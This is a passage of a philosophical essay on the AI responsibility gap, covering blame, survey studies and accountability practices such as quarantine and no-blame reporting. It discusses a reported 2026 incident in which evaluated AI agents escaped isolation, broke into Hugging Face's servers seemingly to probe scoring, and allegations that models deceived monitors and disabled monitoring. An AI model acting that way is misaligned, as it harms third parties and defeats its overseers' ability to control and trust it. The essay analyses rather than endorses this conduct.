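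Kraaijeveld proposes a practical technique from research on implicit bias. People can rehearse a plan such as "if I learn of robot harm but cannot find anyone to blame, I will think that retribution is not the appropriate response" until it becomes automatic. This might help someone who already wants to resist the urge to punish, but the people most likely to scapegoat others don't want to resist it. Gogoshin also doubts that Kraaijeveld answers Danaher, and prefers the philosopher Peter Königs's suggestion that legal sanctions aimed only at preventing harm could satisfy the public's desire for justice. Perhaps they could, but Danaher cites evidence that people are unlikely to support alternatives, such as restorative justice, that leave out retributive criteria altogether.

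### Whom people blame

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2023) turned Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers into an experiment. They recruited 398 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. Participants read that a general had sent an aircraft to attack a factory, and that its pilot had bombed soldiers who were surrendering. The pilot was an experienced human in one version and an autonomous AI system in the other. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

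Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether a human pilot or an AI carried it out. They held the human pilot more responsible than the AI, by 0.89 standard deviations, but the AI's average rating was still above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany. In Japan it was not clearly above or below the middle. Participants also held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI than when he had sent the human pilot, by 0.65 standard deviations. The average rating for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions. Kneer and Christen conclude that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems, but this doesn't fit their results for the general.

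Sparrow expected people to resist the idea that a robot could be morally responsible, but many of these participants did not. The experiment supports Danaher less directly, because it included no questions about punishment. Kneer and Christen also note that the evidence for natural retributivism is mixed, since some psychological data suggest that punishment serves social purposes.

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, did ask about punishment. They surveyed 3,315 Americans and repeated the study with a representative sample of 244, making 3,559 in all. Participants read about a harm in medicine or war. The agent was an AI program, a robot or a human, and worked either alone or under supervision. These are the average ratings in the main sample, on a four-point scale from 0 to 3:

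| Rating | Human | AI program or robot |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 2.34 | 1.48 |
| Punishment | 2.41 | 1.42 |
| Awareness of the act | 1.92 | 0.54 |

So participants wanted some punishment even for machines they considered barely aware of what they were doing. Yet on average they denied that punishing a machine would achieve retribution or deter it from future offences. They also opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay damages. They did think machines could learn from their wrongful actions, and Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want to punish machines in order to reform them. But participants who expected a machine to reform wanted to punish it no more than the others did, which counts against this explanation.

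Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, ran three experiments with a small humanoid robot. The robot told participants that it had seen a runaway train carrying four miners and had not flipped a switch to save them. Flipping it would have killed another miner. The robot told some participants that it felt guilty and ashamed, and gave the others an unemotional account. In the first two experiments, 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people watched the robot on video. In the third, another 106 Dutch people met it in a laboratory.

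On a scale from 1 to 7, the Americans' average rating was 3.13 for blame and 2.64 for punishment, and the Dutch online averages were 2.59 and 2.18. Both groups gave the robot slightly more blame than punishment, despite the paper's title. The title reflects a statistical pattern in the main online analyses, where participants' views about the robot's mind helped to predict how much they would punish it but not how much they would blame it. In the laboratory, participants' views predicted neither, and Lee and colleagues conclude that people there were unwilling to blame or punish the robot.

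People's readiness to blame machines therefore seems to vary with the case. When they do blame the machine, they direct their desire for retribution at the wrong target, and companies could exploit this. Danaher reports studies in which people held a robot more responsible if it looked human and less responsible if it explained what it was doing. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid blame could build human-looking robots that explain very little. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped more punishment by delegating a task to a machine than to a person. Skeptics have reason to worry about this too, since they want to hold careless manufacturers to account in order to prevent harm.

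### Whether blame does what people want from it

So far the argument has assumed that a society loses something valuable if it can't blame anyone. Gogoshin questions this by asking what blame is for. Philosophers have variously said that it deters, teaches people to notice moral reasons, demands respect, protests against a wrong or adjusts a damaged relationship. Gogoshin thinks that these all serve two main aims. One is to reduce harm by cultivating responsible behaviour. The other is to get wrongdoers to repair the harm they have done, for example by apologising, paying compensation and reforming themselves. Gogoshin doesn't include retribution, but agrees that people who do grave and malicious harm can't simply be allowed to get away with it.

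Blame can undermine efforts to cultivate responsible behaviour. Gogoshin cites Hanna Pickard's work on addiction, which found that blame makes it harder for people to change and that holding them responsible without blame works better. Other research suggests that people who lack the skills to cope with blame may stop caring about the moral issue. Blame can also teach people to avoid penalties without teaching them to care about others, as when a driver keeps to the speed limit only to avoid a penalty and not for other people's safety. Blame also helps to enforce a community's norms when those norms are unjust.

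Blame can also get in the way of repair. Many people in prison come from poor and troubled homes and have no means of making amends. Others treat this failure to make amends as a further wrong and blame them again. The skeptic Bruce Waller adds that blaming people for what they can't control often leads to helplessness and apathy.

Gogoshin then asks whether AI threatens either aim. Blame can't make machines behave better, because they don't care about it. But engineers can measure a system's errors, restrict its uses and retrain it before release. People, who do care about blame, still often behave badly. On this view, the more serious danger comes from people who release systems too early or give them too much authority. As for repair, we already cope with harm done by young children and animals without holding them responsible. An apology often repairs little, and engineers can correct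 a machine more easily than anyone can reform a person. Some dissatisfaction will remain, but Gogoshin thinks people could accept it if those affected had proper control over which systems are used. These arguments do not depend on hard incompatibilism.

The evidence shows that blame can backfire, particularly on vulnerable people, but not that it does more harm than good overall. Gogoshin claims only that we can't take its benefits for granted. Findings about addiction may also have little relevance to a company deciding whether to release a car. Fear of public anger might be what makes the company careful, and pedestrians are just as safe whether it acts from fear or concern. The point about measuring errors is weakest for the systems that worried Matthias, which keep changing after testing.

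### Two routes that do not need skepticism

Someone who believes that people do deserve blame can also conclude that the gap is harmless. Demirtas (2023) argues in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI* that blameworthiness depends only on factors internal to a person, such as her beliefs and intentions, and not on the consequences of her action. On this view, what a machine does is at most a consequence of someone's action, so no one is ever responsible for it and the gap arises in every case.

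One of Demirtas's arguments concerns a light switch that, unknown to you, starts a torture machine in the next room. You are not to blame for the torture, so not every actual consequence matters. If only expected consequences matter, then actual consequences are irrelevant, because what people expect may never happen. A third option is that a consequence matters only if it is both expected and actual. Demirtas replies that expectation alone then explains why the consequence matters, and that also requiring it to be actual is arbitrary.

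This argument doesn't rule out the ordinary view that people can be to blame for deaths they cause. A belief must be both true and well supported to count as knowledge, and blame for a death might similarly require both that the person expected it and that it happened. Demirtas does have other arguments against moral luck.

The practical part of Demirtas's case is stronger. Suppose a soldier deploys a drone she knows has not passed its inspections, and it kills a civilian. Demirtas says she deserves blame for deploying it, and would deserve just as much if the civilian had survived, so a court can justly punish her. She can also have duties to the family without being to blame for the death, just as farmers may owe compensation for damage their animals do even when the farmers are not at fault. If she had instead taken every reasonable precaution, the death would be an accident, as it would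 be if she had shot an arrow with the same care. Demirtas agrees with skeptics that the responsibility gap is everywhere, but he thinks the reckless soldier deserves punishment, which they deny.

Königs reached a similar verdict in 2022 without saying that the gap is everywhere. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), quotes him as saying that when gaps occur "we need not be too concerned about them". Königs thinks a gap can arise only if neither carelessness nor malice caused the harm. A careless engineer is still to blame, however autonomous her machine is, so engineers still have an incentive to be careful.

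Champagne considers this position unstable. He argues that responsibility is good, so a gap in it is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. On his view, Königs can deny that there are gaps, but he can't accept them and say they are not a problem. Königs anticipated the objection and replied that if "gap" means a problematic absence of responsibility, there are no gaps. This part of the dispute seems to be about the word "gap", because if a carefully tested car kills someone and no one is blameworthy, the facts are the same whether or not we call them a gap.

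Champagne raises the more substantial objection that engineers can't foresee and limit what a truly autonomous robot does, so it is hard to see how they could be careless about it. He compares such a robot to the revolver in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are tiny cowboys that choose their own direction. It might well be unfair to blame a police officer for the direction a bullet chose. But Champagne also asks whether we would give police officers such guns. Surely we would not, and anyone who did would be at fault. Königs therefore seems right that a machine's autonomy does not excuse releasing it carelessly.

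### What victims lose

None of this will console the pedestrian's family if the engineers were careful. Defenders of resentment say that it does more than call for the wrongdoer to suffer. On their view, a woman who resents an attacker also asserts her own worth and demands that he acknowledge it. Miranda Fricker, as Gogoshin summarises her, holds that blame aims to make the wrongdoer feel remorse and so understand the wrong as the victim does. A machine can't offer remorse. The robot in Lee and colleagues' experiments said that it felt guilty and ashamed, but it was reciting a script.

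Skeptics can reply that much of what victims want does not depend on desert. Pereboom proposes replacing resentment with attitudes such as moral sorrow and disappointment, which can still serve reconciliation, protection and moral reform. Victims can also still protest. One who says "You had no right to do that to me" rejects the way someone treated her, and she can be right even if he does not deserve to suffer. Some victims' families will find sorrow too mild a response to a murder, and skeptics have to admit that giving up resentment would be a real change. But skeptics can still ask the murderer to admit what he did, understand why it was wrong and try to change.

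This answer works less well for machines. Disappointment and protest can change someone only if he can understand and respond to them. Gogoshin accepts that reconciliation and reform depend on reasons-responsiveness, and expects some dissatisfaction to persist even if engineers could build machines that respond to sorrow and disappointment. Even a skeptic can hope that a murderer will repent. AI may take away that hope, because after the bombing in Sparrow's example there may be no one who could repent, since the officer did not choose to kill the soldiers.

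How much this matters depends partly on whether anyone has been wronged. The family of a man killed by lightning has no one to resent, but we don't usually think this adds an injustice to their loss. A death caused by a carefully tested car is similar in some ways, though people did choose to build the car. Gogoshin describes a proposal by Maximilian Kiener, who suggests that those who develop or use an AI system can take on a duty to explain what happened, apologise, check on the well-being of those harmed and take precautions against a repetition. This could give the pedestrian's family much of what they need. It would give less to the relatives of the surrendering soldiers, who will see the bombing as a war crime rather than an accident. The officer can apologise to them for sending the aircraft, but he can't repent of the decision to kill, because he didn't make it.

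## Whether accountability without blame can work for AI

The officer's apology is a way of answering for a harm that doesn't depend on anyone deserving to suffer. Skeptics have proposed several such practices for people, and other philosophers have adapted some of them to AI. A break-in in July 2026 provides a test. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and, without being told to, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the scoring worked.

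In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

### Asking for reasons

Suppose a woman discovers that a friend has lied to her. On Pereboom's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, she can ask him why he lied and whether he thinks it was right. If his answer is unsatisfactory, she can ask him to think about what the lie shows about his character, to apologise and to change. She has a right to protect herself from further lies, and she may want to repair the friendship and help him become more honest. These reasons for confronting him all concern the future,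 and none depends on what he deserves.

Moral conversation, like disappointment and protest, works only if the wrongdoer can respond to moral reasons. Most murderers can take part in such a conversation, but a machine may not be able to. AI may therefore open a gap in forward-looking responsibility as well, and skepticism does not remove it.

Gogoshin raises this problem and answers that people can get the same benefits in other ways. Besides restricting what machines do, engineers can try to build them to follow human standards. Sparrow considers this hopeless, but Gogoshin points out that safety protocols could make machines more predictable even if Sparrow is right. Gogoshin also sees no reason why the machine has to satisfy people's wish to hear someone answer for the harm. The people who built and used the machine can answer instead.

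This reply works for protection, because retraining a machine or taking it out of use protects people whether or not the machine understands why. It mostly works for moral improvement too. If the engineers were careless, they can learn to be more careful, and if they were not, only the machine's behaviour needs to change. It does less for reconciliation, because the engineers, like Sparrow's officer, can answer only for their own decisions.

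Gogoshin wrote in 2024 that AI systems cannot judge whether their own output makes sense. This claim is harder to defend for agents based on language models, which can give reasons for what they did and change course when someone objects. But the reasons they give may not be the real ones, and an agent that accepts criticism in one conversation will usually begin the next one unchanged. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive monitors about their misbehaviour. Investigators may find an agent's account of itself useful as evidence, but Hugging Face would be unwise to accept it as an answer.

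OpenAI's staff can respond to reasons, and so can the company, in the sense that it can explain its decisions, apologise and change its procedures. Its spokesperson says that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. But according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, the main obstacle to an explanation is the company's unwillingness to give one, rather than the nature of AI.

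### Restraining what is dangerous

Some people remain dangerous however much others reason with them. Pereboom proposes the quarantine model for such people, and Caruso develops it further in *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior*. We may quarantine someone with a dangerous infectious disease, even though she is not to blame for catching it, because others have a right to protect themselves. We may detain a dangerous criminal for the same reason, even if he does not deserve it.

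The quarantine analogy also limits what we may do to an offender. Just as a common cold does not justify quarantine, ignoring a stop sign might justify a fine but nothing harsher. We must choose the least restrictive measure that protects people, make detention no more unpleasant than safety requires, and try to rehabilitate those we detain. Caruso adds that we need quarantine only when prevention has failed, so governments should first address causes of crime such as poverty and untreated mental illness.

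Lavazza, Levin and Farina (2023), in *The Quarantine Model and its Limits*, object that nobody can reliably predict who will offend again. Doctors can test for an infection or wait until the incubation period has passed, but parole boards have nothing comparable. If three in four violent offenders would reoffend, a state that detained 400 of them would lock up 100 people who would not have reoffended.

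Lavazza and his co-authors also argue that the model would not deter people who want to commit a single serious crime. Someone who murders a rich uncle may have no reason to kill again, and then the model gives no grounds for detaining him. Pereboom has accepted that the state might sometimes use fines and short prison terms as deterrents. Caruso has not, and thinks we should settle for whatever deterrence results from restraining dangerous people.

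The quarantine model requires only that its target be dangerous, so a machine can qualify without understanding anything. The model's limits on restraint are harder to apply to machines, because they exist mainly to protect the person detained. If a machine has no interests, restraining it too much doesn't wrong it, and locking away a hundred harmless machines is merely wasteful. Other people's interests still matter, since withdrawing a medical system that makes occasional mistakes, for example, might cause more deaths than it prevents. And if a machine might have interests, its makers have some reason to pause it and keep a copy instead of deleting it, provided this is just as safe.

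Engineers have an advantage over parole boards because they can put many copies of a system through the same test. But the results are a good guide only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. Testing also has its own dangers, as when the agents got out of OpenAI's isolated environment, which was a kind of quarantine.

The model can also guide how courts treat companies. A judge who followed the rule of least restriction would order OpenAI to isolate its tests better before considering a ban on them. Deterrence is a bigger problem, since a company could profit from one reckless release and then sincerely promise never to do it again. Pereboom accepted fines as deterrents for human offenders, and a similar concession seems necessary for companies.

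### Reporting mistakes without fear

Many accidents result from ordinary mistakes by people who are not dangerous. Waller (2017), in *Beyond Moral Responsibility to a System that Works*, argues that blaming people for mistakes makes accidents more likely. In his example, air traffic control, managers used to assume that any error was due to negligence, so controllers hid small errors until one caused a near miss or a crash. The managers then fired the controller and left the underlying cause in place. Under the no-blame systems approach, managers encouraged controllers to report small errors, looked for patterns in the reports, and added checks to catch errors in time.

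In a later article, which Gogoshin quotes, Waller tells a similar story about Toyota. The company used to fire assembly workers for mistakes, so workers hid them, and Toyota's cars were notoriously bad. It then began treating workers who reported problems as valuable contributors, and earned a reputation for quality.

The evidence behind these stories is thin. For Toyota, Waller cites a 2011 article in a trade magazine, *Quality Digest*, called "Solving Toyota's Quality Problems". By then Toyota had recalled millions of cars because their accelerator pedals could stick or catch on floor mats. Even with this approach on its assembly line, the company misled customers about these faults, as it admitted in 2014 when it agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a US Justice Department criminal investigation.

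Waller's 2017 article gives no error rates for air traffic control. The later article says that errors fell dramatically, citing a newsletter from the US aviation regulator and a collection of essays. Error rates from before and after the change would be hard to compare anyway, because controllers who don't fear punishment report more of their errors.

There is better evidence that punishment discourages reporting. Dekker, in *Just culture*, cites a case in which incident reports fell by half after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. Organisations also seem to affect safety. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, notes that the risk of being in a fatal accident varied between airlines in 1995, even though airlines around the world fly similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. This doesn't show that the safer airlines blamed people less.

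Aviation authorities sometimes withhold punishment after a fatal mistake. In 1991 Robin Wascher, a controller in Los Angeles, cleared an airliner to land on a runway where a smaller plane was waiting, and 35 people died. No one punished her, according to Asterisk's *Why You've Never Been in a Plane Crash*, and she later gave investigators an honest account of what she remembered.

But aviation does not excuse everything. Dekker quotes the view that a no-blame culture is "neither feasible nor desirable". A 2014 EU regulation protects aviation staff who make honest mistakes, but not those guilty of gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Skeptics can accept these exceptions if sanctions against reckless people prevent harm. Waller himself thought that punishment is sometimes unavoidable, though always unjust.

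Accountability without blame works only if people notice errors and are willing to report them once it is safe. Engineers at an AI company can meet both conditions. Machines don't fear dismissal, and engineers can often read a record of what a machine did. But a machine that loses reward whenever it reports an error may learn to hide its errors, much as Toyota's workers did.

One worry is that companies would escape accountability by attributing every accident to a faulty system and saying that no one has to answer for it. In medicine, however, the systems approach seems to have had the opposite effect. An interview on PSNet, a US government website about patient safety, describes how the approach shifted concerns about liability onto organisations, which led to a backlash.

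A sensible arrangement would protect employees who report errors but still make the company pay for the harm. The company would then have its own reason to hide errors. Bonta's case against OpenAI draws partly on OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring. Other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer. Governments could counter this by requiring companies to report serious incidents and by treating those that conceal them much more severely than those that disclose them.

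### Answering for harm without being at fault

Some harm will occur even if everyone is careful. Waller thinks people can take charge of a project without deserving blame if it fails, and he calls this take-charge responsibility. For example, someone who organises a conference takes charge of inviting the speakers and booking the rooms. If a snowstorm keeps the speakers away, few people would blame her. Skeptics say she would not deserve blame even if the conference failed because she was lazy. Take-charge responsibility requires the ability to plan a project and carry it out, so engineers and companies can have it. Some AI agents may have this ability too, but people still have to take charge of what the agents are allowed to do.

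In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that a person is strictly answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous for the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The driver owes the parents an explanation, an acknowledgement of his part in the death and an assurance that he took care.

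Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father fails to take his children to the beach today, his reason for taking them becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. Kiener thinks that the driver's obligation to guard against accidents similarly becomes an obligation to answer to the parents. The cases are not quite alike, because the father didn't do what he had reason to do, whereas the driver took every reasonable precaution. Kiener's argument therefore depends more on the claim that the driver would show disrespect by walking away, which is plausible enough without Gardner's theory.

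Many people meet Kiener's conditions when an AI system causes harm. In one of his examples, Carol designs a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan fits tyres that grip badly on wet roads. The software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan must both answer for it. Kiener concludes that AI leads to too much responsibility, not too little. It is impractical to make everyone answer, and arbitrary to pick out a few people. One way out is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. Kiener (2022) argues in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* that a simple declaration is enough to do this, even after the harm has occurred.

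In the Hugging Face case, the people who designed the test, built the isolated environment and approved the experiment all seem answerable, whether or not they were careless. The people who maintained the software with the unknown flaw that the agents exploited may be answerable too. OpenAI's managers could declare themselves answerable for the whole incident, so that Hugging Face would not have to find the right engineer. The agents also contributed to the harm, but they probably had no obligation to guard against it. Kiener adds that blame may be appropriate if an investigation finds that someone was at fault. Skeptics can reject this claim and still accept the rest of his account.

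Gogoshin wants the legitimate stakeholders in an AI system to control whether it goes into use. They should agree to its use only if they know what it does, how often it fails, and whether it is necessary and in the public interest. Under this proposal, they then share responsibility for the results and can treat mistakes as opportunities for improvement.

Gogoshin does not specify exactly who the stakeholders are, and this matters for the Hugging Face case. The agents were still in testing, and Hugging Face had no say in the test. If the stakeholders include everyone an escaped agent might harm, they include most internet users. In practice, a regulator would have to consent on their behalf and oversee testing as well as public release.

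### Compensation and the California lawsuit

Explanations and apologies don't pay for damage. The legal counterpart of answering without fault is liability without fault. In common-law countries, for example, employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers themselves did nothing wrong.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies liability without fault to software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider the effects of any ability to keep learning after release, the feature that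 worried Matthias. Manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that no one could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence for some products.

The directive could help the family of a pedestrian killed by a defective self-driving car, but not Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it.

Bonta is suing under California law, arguing that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance. He wants the court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. Changing the practices could help contain future agents, and taking the profits could deter other companies. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover its losses. OpenAI can also explain what happened and help repair the damage without waiting for a court.

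None of these forms of accountability makes anyone suffer because they deserve it. If skeptics are right, no court could impose deserved punishment in this case or any other. If they are wrong, and someone at OpenAI knowingly took an unjustifiable risk, that person may deserve blame that these forms leave out.
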